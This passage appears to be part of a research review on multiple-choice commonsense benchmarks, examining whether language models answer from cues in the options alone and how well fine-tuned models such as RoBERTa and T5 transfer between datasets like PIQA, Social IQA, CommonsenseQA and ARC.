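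To check for memorisation, the researchers restored the question but made all four options blank or identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. None did much better than the baseline. This makes memorised letters an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have recognised the wording of a correct answer. The researchers also had the models guess the missing question. In 43 ARC cases where Meta's LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct answer, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

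*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, extends this to newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model took every test with and without the questions, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

All the models scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-dataset pairs without the question. With the question, it did so in 25 of 36 according to the results section, though the introduction gives 27. The answer-only gains on ARC were mostly small:

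| Model, ARC options only | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% |

On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question than without it, so cues in the options can't account for the whole score. The critics' interpretation fits SuperGPQA better, because GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the questions as with them when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, they did better with the questions than without them, which suggests that reasoning helped them use the questions.

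To find out how the models chose their answers, one researcher read 180 explanations that three models had written for answer-only ARC items and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labeled 20 of them, and the two agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | Example from a model's explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling a fact | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
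| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger regard only the last strategy as a shallow shortcut. Most explanations used the other strategies, which draw on skills the test is supposed to measure or on skills beyond those. On ARC, using a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. They also list explanations that don't support the chosen answer as a predictor of failure, but the published p-value is 0.067, above the 0.05 threshold. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

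When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original ARC question in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. A model that works out the missing question and then answers it has arguably done more than the item asks.

These percentages don't show how much of the answer-only score comes from guessing the question, because they cover only explanations in which the model tried to guess it. A model might also recall a question it saw in training, although none of the guesses matched the original word for word. Patterns are also hard to distinguish from shallow cues. For example, picking the one renewable resource out of four takes knowledge about resources, but it is also the test-taker's trick of choosing the odd one out.

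The researchers also ran three checks on whether the explanations describe what determined the choice. First, models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Second, in over 90% of cases, GPT-5 could tell from an explanation which option the model had picked. Third, when the researchers altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing it with "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

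These checks make the explanations more credible but can't prove them accurate. A model that can identify a banana as out of place among scientific aims may still be unable to report a slight preference for a certain phrase or length. The study therefore treats the explanations as soft evidence. ARC is also a science test, so a model can often pick out the one true statement by recalling a fact. That may be less common on Social IQA, where options such as tasting food and mopping a floor are both things people do.

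Legal exams give a clearer example of a model using knowledge to answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's exams for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code can spot the wrong phrase without the question. Picking answers by searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording did much worse than guessing, so copied text doesn't explain the score.

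Ovcharov also found that a small answer-only success can come from favoring one answer letter, rather than from knowledge or a cue in the wording. On a filtered version of the exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it chose A on 92% of the items, and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters.

### Are items with shortcuts easier?

Like COPA's easy and hard items, Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker offers a way to check whether cues in the options help a model that also has the question. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and then fail to guess the question. Models answered 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The share with shortcuts was higher for commonsense benchmarks, at 31% for HellaSwag and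 23% for Social IQA.

They then gave ten models the full items. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 74% on items with shortcuts and 79% on the rest. The models also scored lower on items with shortcuts in PIQA and CommonsenseQA. On Social IQA, they averaged 80% on both kinds of items.

This counts against the idea that cues in the options produce most of the score, but the comparison isn't quite fair. An item whose question is easy to guess is probably easy in general, and the rule puts it in the group without shortcuts. Matching the two groups for difficulty would make the comparison fairer. The labels are also imperfect, since the best automated judge agreed with people on 82% of the items in a validation sample.

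### How much do the options help?

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, make the case for the critical reading. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared accuracy when a model sees the options before it reasons with accuracy when it has to answer freely. To allow for lucky guesses, they calculate

E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free) / k]

where A_options and A_free are the two accuracies and k is the number of options. (This is a rearranged form of their formula.) The part in brackets is the score of a model that knows as much as its free answers suggest and guesses the rest. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without four options should score 70% with them. If it scores 90%, then E is 20 points.

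They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. Not every strong model can have gained that much, since OpenAI's o3 answered 77% correctly without options and so could gain at most 23 points. Still, almost all the models gained more than guessing could explain. Of the cases in which reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% were accounted for by the models picking the option nearest to their own free answer.

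Raman and colleagues also removed the questions. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA were the easiest to answer from the options alone, and all but one of the reasoning models scored over 80% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%. When "none of the above" sometimes replaced the correct option, the reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time, so some of the drop in their lead probably came from treating the items as trick questions.

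They call the gain from the options "exploitation". That label fits a model that picks the messiest number, but it doesn't fit every use of the options. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models. Commonsense questions also tend to have many sensible answers. Someone who is asked where to watch a river's water fall without getting wet might reasonably say "behind a window", which doesn't match the benchmark's answer, "bridge".

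In other tests, removing the answer options sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), withholding the options from medical exam questions lowered models' average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. But in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better without options on a test about what people believe about each other's beliefs. With options, they tended to look for ways to justify each one instead of working through the story. Removing the options lowered the accuracy of a model without step-by-step reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. So a drop in accuracy without options shows that the options help a model, but not whether they help by providing a cue, by letting it recognise the answer, or by indicating what kind of answer is expected.

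### Testing a single item

To separate the two readings for one item, researchers need to change the question and the cue independently. They would start with an item that the model gets right both with and without the question, and make two changes:

1. Keep the options word for word and write a new question that makes a different option correct. The new question should differ from the old one as little as possible, or word matching could find the new answer.
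2. Keep the question and remove the suspected cue from the options, without changing which one is correct.

| | Model follows the new question | Model keeps its old choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Still right without the cue** | The question probably decides | Some other cue probably decides |
| **Wrong without the cue** | It probably uses both | The cue probably decides |

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the idea behind the second change to models that look for the mistake in an AI agent's failed attempt at a task. If a cue moves but the mistake does not, any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. For either change, researchers would need several versions of each item, with the options in different orders, because a model can also switch answers by chance.

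Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did part of this for an ARC item about demonstrating an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. The options were a car engine (correct), a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle. This identifies the cue, but the researchers didn't give Gemini the question in this test. If Gemini chose the stove when given the question, it wouldn't need the cue to get the item right.

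Some items don't allow the first change. In PIQA's item about separating an egg yolk, the distractor describes something that can't work, so no goal would make it correct. That item can't show whether a model read the question.

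## Do models trained on one commonsense dataset succeed on another?

Models trained on one commonsense dataset usually beat guessing on another, but they score well below models trained on the second dataset itself. Sometimes they do no better than a language model with no training in answering questions. The datasets are all supposed to test common sense, so a model that had learned it from one of them should do well on the rest. Models may fall short because they learned shortcuts that work only on the dataset they were trained on, or because the new dataset's questions cover different things or are posed differently.

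### One system and five datasets

Kejriwal and Shen tried every combination of five datasets. Three of them were HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA. The other two were:

- aNLI, which gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two explanations connects them. In one item, Jim is working on a project and luckily finds "it" on a nearby shelf. Either he had been missing an item (gold) or he needed a certain animal.
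- CycIC, the Cyc Intelligence Challenge, which covers time, places, objects and simple logic, generally with five options. One item says that Rob honoured Will and Cliff maligned him, and asks who made Will feel happy.

The study used a publicly available RoBERTa ensemble built by other researchers. The ensemble was fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, and each resulting model was tested on all five development sets. Some items needed reformatting, but their wording stayed the same.

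| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aNLI | **81.9%** | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | **83.5%** | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | **75.6%** | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | **76.9%** | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | **81.1%** |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | about 20% |

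The figures in bold are for models tested on the dataset they were trained on. Every other figure in the same column is lower but still above chance. The HellaSwag model, for instance, scored 83.5% on HellaSwag, 68.1% on aNLI and 35.1% on CycIC.

To compare the drops, they defined performance loss as

loss = (A_in − A_out) / A_in

where A_in is the accuracy on a dataset of the model trained on it, and A_out is the accuracy there of a model trained on something else. On CycIC, the HellaSwag model's loss is (81.1 − 35.1) / 81.1, or 57%. On PIQA, the aNLI model's loss is only 7%.

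Kejriwal and Shen expected the biggest losses between datasets on narrow subjects, such as Social IQA and PIQA, and smaller ones when the training set was broad, but the results didn't follow this pattern. Losses were always low on PIQA and high on Social IQA, though both are narrow. Training on HellaSwag, which they consider broad, gave losses of 17% on aNLI, 33% on Social IQA and 57% on CycIC. Training on PIQA gave almost the same losses (17%, 34% and 54%). They conclude that differences in subject can't fully explain the losses, and that the most plausible remaining explanation is that the model learned biases of its training dataset.

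The study uses two kinds of significance test. The paired test compares two models on the same items, and all 20 drops were significant at the 99% level. The unpaired test compares one model's accuracy on two different datasets. Most of those differences were also significant, but the difference between the HellaSwag model's accuracy on HellaSwag and on aNLI reportedly was not, even at the 90% level. That is hard to believe, because the gap between 83.5% of 10,042 items and 68.1% of 1,532 is about twelve standard errors. The unpaired test matters less, though, because the datasets have different chance levels. Neither test accounts for random variation between training runs, since the study reports no repeated runs.

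In the journal article *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2023) argue that a model should not lose too much accuracy across independent commonsense benchmarks, "at least in aggregate", whichever one it was trained on. In *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, Shen writes that benchmark scores may therefore overestimate how well a model would handle new commonsense problems that have no training set. Shen adds that the project had not tested GPT-type models.

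### Measuring the loss from chance level

The published measure treats zero as the worst possible score, but random guessing gets about half the items right on a two-option test. If a PIQA model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 50%, it would be doing no better than guessing, yet its published loss would be only 34%. On CycIC, a fall to chance level, from 81.1% to 20%, would count as a 75% loss. Losses on PIQA and aNLI therefore look small partly because those tests have only two options.

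A simple correction is to divide by the part of the accuracy that lies above chance:

corrected loss = (A_in − A_out) / (A_in − chance level)

The loss is 0% if the model does as well as one trained on the test dataset, and 100% if it does no better than guessing. Each cell below gives the published loss, then the corrected one. The corrected figures are recalculated from the accuracies above and don't appear in the article.

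| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aNLI | – | 27% / 38% | 7% / 21% | 31% / 55% | 45% / 60% |
| HellaSwag | 17% / 43% | – | 8% / 22% | 33% / 58% | 57% / 75% |
| PIQA | 17% / 44% | 32% / 46% | – | 34% / 59% | 54% / 72% |
| Social IQA | 16% / 41% | 28% / 39% | 9% / 27% | – | 37% / 50% |
| CycIC | 23% / 60% | 41% / 59% | 17% / 50% | 36% / 63% | – |
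| Average | 18% / 47% | 32% / 46% | 10% / 30% | 33% / 59% | 48% / 64% |

The correction raises every loss and changes the two-option tests most. On the published measure, models lost 18% on aNLI and 32% on HellaSwag, but after the correction the two losses are level. PIQA still has the smallest average loss and CycIC the largest, but CycIC's is now about twice PIQA's, down from almost five times.

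The correction also weakens one of Kejriwal and Shen's arguments. They reject the explanation that PIQA is easy and CycIC is hard, because models tested on the dataset they were trained on get similar scores across datasets, between 75% and 83%. But 75.6% with two options is 51% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while 81.1% with five options is 76% of the way, so the datasets are less evenly matched than the raw scores suggest.

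### What RoBERTa could do without the training

A model that scores 70% on PIQA after training on aNLI may have learned something useful from aNLI, but it may also have been able to score 70% before training on any of these datasets. Kejriwal and Shen didn't test a model without such training, but other researchers have. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) turned each question-option pair into a piece of text, hid one token at a time, and measured how well the large version of RoBERTa predicted it. They took the option that made the text most predictable as the model's answer.

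| Tested on | RoBERTa, no question-answering training | Trained on another dataset | Trained on this dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aNLI | 65.5% | 62.8% to 68.8% | 81.9% |
| PIQA | 67.6% | 62.8% to 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Social IQA | 47.3% | 49.3% to 53.1% | 76.9% |

The last two columns are from Kejriwal and Shen. The comparison is rough because they used an ensemble and scored options differently, but training on another commonsense dataset seems to have added very little. Models trained this way average about one point above the untrained RoBERTa on aNLI, level with it on PIQA, and four points above it on Social IQA. Training on the test's own dataset adds 8 to 30 points.

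So the aNLI model's modest loss on PIQA isn't much of a success for transfer. Most of its 70.2% could have come from pretraining.

Shen and Kejriwal (2022) report a conflicting result in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*. They found that RoBERTa without fine-tuning scores 50% on PIQA and 51% on aNLI, which is about chance. The scores are probably this low because their version answered through an added output layer, which normally starts with random values. Ma and colleagues did not use such a layer, so their figures are a better guide to what the model learned in pretraining.

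Models trained on different datasets also tend to succeed and fail on the same items, as expected if they rely on shared knowledge from pretraining. On PIQA, all four models trained on other datasets were correct on the same 41% of items and wrong on the same 10%. If their answers had been independent, those figures would have been about 21% and 1%. Some of this overlap must arise because some items are easier than others.

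When the four outside models all missed an item on aNLI or PIQA, they always chose the same wrong answer, but each item has only one wrong answer to choose. The pattern therefore doesn't support Kejriwal and Shen's suggestion that models might tend to select some options regardless of the question, though the suggestion may still be right.

### Giving a model the wrong question

Shen and Kejriwal later tested the hypothesis properly on four of the five datasets. They kept each item's options but replaced its question with one from another item, then counted how often the fine-tuned RoBERTa ensemble still chose the original gold answer. A model with no preferences among the options should pick that answer no more often than chance.

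| Dataset | Trained on it, right question | Trained on it, wrong question | Trained on another dataset, right question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | 75.6% | 72% | 62.8% to 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 61% | 49.0% to 61.1% |
| aNLI | 81.9% | 59% | 62.8% to 68.8% |
| Social IQA | 76.9% | 40% | 49.3% to 53.1% |

On PIQA, a model trained on the dataset but given an irrelevant goal did better than every model given the right goal but trained on other datasets. Its advantage must come largely from having learned which kinds of solution tend to be correct in PIQA. It could have learned to use a cue in the writing or to better identify which instructions would work.

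By contrast, the Social IQA model chose the gold answer only 40% of the time when given the wrong question, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Favoring certain options regardless of the question therefore can't explain most of its 24-point lead over models trained on other datasets. The lead could still come from a cue that links the question to the options, or from knowledge about people that models don't learn from the other datasets.

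Models trained on other datasets lose the least on PIQA, whose answer options contain the strongest cues relative to its full score. They lose the most on Social IQA, whose options contain the weakest. If these cues were the main obstacle to transfer, the order should be the opposite. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule in either direction, but these results count against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation.

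### Four tests on four datasets

Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Shortcutted Commonsense* that several imperfect tests that agreed would be more convincing than one. They used PIQA, CommonsenseQA, the Challenge Set of the ARC science questions, and ARCT, the argument task on which BERT had fallen to 50%. They used the cleaned version of ARCT, in which Niven and Kao's mirrored items cancel out cues such as "not".

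The researchers fine-tuned five language models five times each on every dataset. RoBERTa did best, averaging 81.5% on ARCT, 41.1% on ARC, 78.9% on PIQA and 73.3% on CommonsenseQA, so they chose it for the tests. They also ran most of the tests on COMET(BART), which had been further trained on a database of commonsense facts. They hoped this training would make it less dependent on shortcuts, but it proved about as vulnerable as RoBERTa.

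The table gives RoBERTa's results on the first three tests. The full-item scores are from a single run and are slightly higher than the averages.

| | ARCT | ARC | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Full item | 83.1% | 43.5% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Without the question (ARCT: without the reason) | 78.5% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 21.8% |
| After word replacement | 47.6% | 15.7% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
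| Test items that overlap with pretraining text | 0% | 1.2% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

Branco and colleagues retrained the models on items with a part missing. On PIQA, RoBERTa scored 73.5% from the two solutions alone, keeping 80% of its advantage over guessing. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 21.8% from the answer options alone, keeping 3% of its advantage. With 1,221 items, that score isn't reliably different from chance. On ARCT, it scored 78.5% from the claim and the two possible assumptions, without the reason. Without the claim, it scored exactly 50%, because the mirrored items then have identical inputs but opposite correct answers.

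They call PIQA's result a strong sign of shortcuts. They briefly reject the possibility that one solution is often nonsense regardless of the goal, but don't report a count. That seems too quick, because in items like the one about separating an egg yolk, one solution would fail for any goal.

The TextFooler attack, which Niu and colleagues had also used, replaces words with synonyms. It made RoBERTa lose 27% of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, 43% on ARCT, 61% on PIQA and 64% on ARC. In one ARC item, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option was enough to make RoBERTa choose it.

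Branco and colleagues take this as further evidence that CommonsenseQA has fewer shortcuts. But its very short options give TextFooler few words to replace, unlike PIQA's long solutions. The two solutions to a PIQA goal are also often nearly identical, so a slightly inexact synonym could blur the difference that makes one of them right. The researchers set strict limits on similarity, though looser than an earlier study of such attacks recommended.

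A search for word sequences from the test items in five collections of pretraining text and the commonsense database found the most overlap for PIQA. RoBERTa scored 83.5% on PIQA's overlapping items and 78.9% on the others, but leaving out the overlapping items would lower its overall score by only 0.6 points. The difference was much larger on ARC, at 71.4% against 43.2%, but only 14 of its 1,172 test items (1.2%) overlapped. Exact matching misses paraphrases. Still, memorised test items are an unlikely cause of the suspicious results, because ARCT had some of the most suspicious results and no overlap.

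**Cross-dataset transfer.** Finally, they tested each fine-tuned RoBERTa on the other three datasets.

| Trained on | Training items | ARCT | ARC | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARCT | 2,420 | **83.1%** | 31.0% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| ARC | 1,119 | 58.9% | **43.5%** | 62.7% | 34.3% |
| PIQA | 16,113 | 59.7% | 23.0% | **79.5%** | 55.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 62.7% | 38.4% | 68.7% | **73.8%** |

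Among models not trained on the dataset being tested, the CommonsenseQA model did best on ARC, PIQA and ARCT. After correcting for chance, its score dropped by 28% on ARC, 37% on PIQA and 62% on ARCT. The PIQA model scored 23.0% on ARC, which is slightly below chance and consistent with guessing.

### Does the dataset with the fewest shortcuts transfer best?

Branco and colleagues argue that CommonsenseQA probably has the fewest shortcuts, because models did no better than chance on it without the question and their accuracy fell least when words were replaced. A model that can't rely on shortcuts has to learn something more general, which would explain why models trained on CommonsenseQA transferred best to other datasets. The weaker transfer from ARCT, ARC and PIQA suggests that models trained on those datasets had learned shortcuts.

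The argument is reasonable, but it depends on one dataset out of four. If transfer had nothing to do with shortcuts, CommonsenseQA would still have come out on top one time in four. Other differences between the datasets could also explain its success. Branco and colleagues point out that it covers a very broad range of everyday topics, whereas PIQA is about physical tasks and ARC about school science. Its format may help too. CommonsenseQA and ARC both ask ordinary questions with four or five options, and CommonsenseQA's lead over PIQA as a training set is largest on ARC, at 15 points. On ARCT the lead is only three points, which could be chance with 888 test items.

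The datasets also differ in size. The two small ones, ARC and ARCT, were poor training sets for PIQA and CommonsenseQA. In Kejriwal and Shen's study, the smallest training set, CycIC, also gave the worst transfer in almost every column. A model may need several thousand items just to learn how to use its new output layer.

Two results don't fit the shortcut account. Training RoBERTa on PIQA, which is supposedly full of shortcuts, gave the best transfer to CommonsenseQA. The model scored 55.2%, ten points above the untrained RoBERTa that Ma and colleagues tested. Training on ARC transferred badly, even though RoBERTa scored just 24.5% on ARC from the answer options alone, which made ARC seem as free of shortcuts as CommonsenseQA. Branco and colleagues suspect that ARC contains shortcuts partly because COMET(BART) scored 34.4% on it without the question, but the transfer experiment used RoBERTa.

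The untrained baseline also makes CommonsenseQA's success look smaller. Its model scored 68.7% on PIQA, and RoBERTa scored 67.6% with no question-answering training.

The researchers then looked for the shortcuts themselves, applying Niven and Kao's measures of coverage and productivity to single words and pairs of words:

| Dataset | Example of a cue | Items where it applies | How often it marks the gold answer | Chance level |
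| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARCT (cleaned) | not | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| ARC | and | 6% | 41% | 25% |
| PIQA | a | 10% | 52% | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | music store | 1% | 34% | 20% |

None of these cues could produce results like the 73.5% on PIQA. Using "a" as a cue would raise a guesser's accuracy from 50% to 50.2%. Branco and colleagues count a cue as useful only if it marks the correct answer more often than chance, so they leave out words that mark wrong answers. In PIQA, when only one option contains "the", that option is wrong 60% of the time. Including such cues wouldn't change the conclusion, because this one applies to only 5% of items.

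They found no useful imbalance in the position of the gold answer either, and suggest that the remaining shortcuts may be combinations of words or patterns in the model's internal features. Shen and Kejriwal checked the position of the gold answer, the length of the options and the words that options share with the question, but none of these explained the model's preferences. Many weak cues could still add up, as they did on COPA. Until someone identifies them, the evidence for shortcuts in PIQA comes only from the scores.

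The researchers' own descriptions of the transfer results differ. *Shortcutted Commonsense* concludes that the models have a reduced capacity to generalise. Branco's (2021) master's thesis on the same experiments, *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning with Language Models*, says in its Portuguese summary that the models are mostly able to transfer their knowledge to other tasks. Both descriptions fit the results, because eleven of the twelve transfer scores are above chance but all twelve are below the scores of models trained on the dataset used for the test.

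### Weighing the explanations

The number of answer options does not explain the differences in loss. PIQA and aNLI both have two options, yet the average corrected loss is 30% on one and 47% on the other. Social IQA has fewer options than HellaSwag but a larger loss.

Format includes the number of options, the length and style of the text, and whether an item asks a question or leaves a sentence unfinished. Fine-tuning can tie a model to a format. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), a language model answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False" after 300 steps of training on true-or-false items. RoBERTa can't fail in this way, because it only gives each option a score, but it could still misjudge options that are much longer or shorter than the ones it trained on.

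Format can't be the only cause, because SWAG and HellaSwag both ask for the right ending out of four and share some source material. Zellers and colleagues found that training on SWAG instead of HellaSwag lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 12 points, and the reverse switch lowered accuracy on SWAG by 15. SWAG models scored 28% on HellaSwag's WikiHow items, barely above the 25% chance level. SWAG has no how-to articles, so unfamiliar subject matter may be responsible, but the wrong endings also came from a process designed to fool models.

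Ma and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on subject and format, because they controlled what RoBERTa trained on. They automatically generated two sets of questions from databases of everyday facts. One set used ATOMIC, a database about events and people's reactions that was also the source for Social IQA. The other used facts about objects and concepts, mainly from databases such as ConceptNet, the source for CommonsenseQA. Each question had one true answer and two distractors taken from other facts. RoBERTa trained on these questions but never on the benchmarks.

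| RoBERTa's additional training | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 47.3% | 67.6% |
| Facts about people, as sentences | 43.8% | 53.9% | 65.8% |
| Facts about people, as questions | 64.2% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Facts about concepts, as sentences | 57.3% | 49.3% | 67.2% |
| Facts about concepts, as questions | 67.9% | 54.8% | 72.0% |
| Facts about people, as questions whose distractors resemble the question | 55.6% | 51.6% | 70.6% |

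The subject of the training questions clearly matters. Training on questions about people led to scores eight points higher on Social IQA than training on questions about concepts, but four points lower on CommonsenseQA. There was no difference on PIQA, which has no special connection to either source.

In some cases, practice in choosing among options mattered even more. The facts about people did not help RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA when it trained on them as plain sentences, but they raised its score by 19 points when it trained on them as questions. Format may not account for the whole difference, because RoBERTa also trained by a different method in each case, filling in hidden words in the sentences and ranking the options in the questions. *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, a later paper by Ma and several of the same colleagues, reaches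 a compatible conclusion. It finds that fine-tuning teaches a model both the content and the structure of a task, at the risk of overfitting.

The last row of the table comes close to a direct test of the shortcut explanation. The subject and format are the same as in the third row, but Ma and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the question. Accuracy fell by nine points on CommonsenseQA and by eleven or twelve on Social IQA. They suggest that the model had learned to pick the option least like the question, which works on the generated items but fails on real ones. They didn't check this, and there is another possible explanation: distractors close to the question might more often be true answers, which would teach the model errors. If Ma and colleagues are right, an artefact in the training data can by itself lower transfer accuracy by about ten points.

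Labelling conventions have been studied the least. When several options are defensible, only a model trained on the dataset can learn which kind its makers preferred. In one Social IQA item quoted by Kejriwal and Shen, Quinn cries because nobody loves them, and the options for how Quinn feels are "depressed", "lonely" and "all alone". In a PIQA item, the choice is between putting the filling "onto" or "into" a hard taco shell, and all four models not trained on PIQA got it wrong. People agree with Social IQA's gold answers on only about 85% of items, so conventions could affect a fair number of its items.

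Debatable labels can't explain every failure. One CycIC item, whose label nobody would dispute, asks which of an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase is usually the biggest. The model trained on CycIC got it right, and the other four models all chose the same wrong answer. Either RoBERTa's knowledge of sizes was poor before it was trained on CycIC, or the unusual wording, "Pick the thing which is usually bigger than the others", kept the other models from using that knowledge.

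### The experiments that are missing

Neither transfer study isolates a single cause for its results. Both would be more informative if they included an untrained RoBERTa for comparison, used training sets of equal size and repeated the training several times for each transfer score. Repeated runs matter because small datasets can give erratic results. For example, Branco and colleagues found that BART, another of their five language models, averaged 65.5% on ARCT with a standard deviation of 15 points over five runs.

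Other experiments would target one explanation each:

- **Cues.** Train one model on a dataset with artefacts and another on a version of it with twin items that cancel them, then test both on a second dataset. If cues are what prevents transfer, the second model should do better there. Balanced COPA would make this possible, but Kavumba and colleagues tested their models only on COPA.
- **Format.** Rewrite the same items in two formats, train on one and test on the other. *SATQuest* (2025) does this for logic problems. Training a language model on a mathematical version hardly improved its performance on equivalent problems told as stories. That is a warning for commonsense research, because the underlying task was the same and the skill still didn't carry over.
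- **Subject.** Train on two datasets made by the same people with the same procedure but on different subjects. Ma and colleagues come near this with generated questions, though their two sources also differ in style.
- **Labelling conventions.** Score only the items on which several people, none of whom have seen the dataset, agree with the gold answer. If outside models catch up on those items, conventions explain part of the gap.

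A fifth experiment would separate missing knowledge from other causes of failure. Researchers could add a few hundred items from the second dataset to the training data, much as Geva and colleagues did with items from unfamiliar writers. That few items can't teach a model much about the world, but they can show it what the questions look like and which kinds of answers tend to be correct. A quick rise in accuracy would suggest that the model had struggled with the format, conventions or cues, while a slow rise would suggest that it lacked knowledge the first dataset didn't teach. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) tested a different approach, training on several full commonsense datasets at once. Adding other datasets did improve results, but the model also trained on the dataset used to test it.

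## Can training be changed so that the skill carries over?

Changes to training can make a model better at commonsense benchmarks it has never trained on, but much of the improvement may come from practice at choosing among written answers. Kejriwal and Shen showed how much accuracy a model trained on one benchmark can lose on another. Researchers have tried to make learning more general by training models on several benchmarks, on questions generated from databases of facts, and on explanations of the right answers. They have also tried repeatedly checking during training whether what the model learns works on items without obvious cues.

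### Training on several benchmarks

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* groups six benchmarks into a collection called RAINBOW: aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA, WinoGrande and CosmosQA. The researchers used Google's T5, a language model that writes its answers as text. Training it on five of the benchmarks and then on the sixth alone usually worked best. For a T5 with 770 million parameters, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over training on the sixth benchmark only. Training on all six together, without a final stage on a single benchmark, was riskier and lowered accuracy on WinoGrande from 77.0% to 72.1%.

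The gain looks larger in terms of the training data it saves. Let f(n) be the accuracy of a model trained on n items from the target benchmark alone, and g(n) its accuracy with n target items plus training on other benchmarks. The researchers' cost-equivalent curve plots, for every n,

m = g⁻¹(f(n))

Extra training on other datasets saves data if the model then needs fewer items from the target dataset to match a model without that training. On CommonsenseQA, which isn't part of RAINBOW, a model that also trained on RAINBOW needed about 5,000 items to match what a model without that training achieved with about 10,000.

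That estimate is rough, because accuracy hardly changes at this end of the curve. The model trained only on CommonsenseQA gained just 1.2 points when its training set grew from 5,334 items to 9,741. The saving is much clearer when target items are scarce:

| CommonsenseQA training items | 4 | 10 | 91 | 865 | 5,334 | 9,741 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA only | 19.9% | 35.1% | 53.6% | 63.2% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
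| RAINBOW first | 59.5% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 68.1% | 72.9% | 72.6% |

After RAINBOW, ten CommonsenseQA items were worth as much as 865 without it.

Such learning curves help distinguish missing knowledge from unfamiliarity with a dataset. A model that had trained on the other five benchmarks scored 33.6% on Social IQA, which is chance level, after training on four of its questions, and 65.0% after ten. Six more questions can't have taught it much about people, so it must have had most of the knowledge already. The extra questions probably taught it what form its answer should take. Reaching 75.5% took the full training set.

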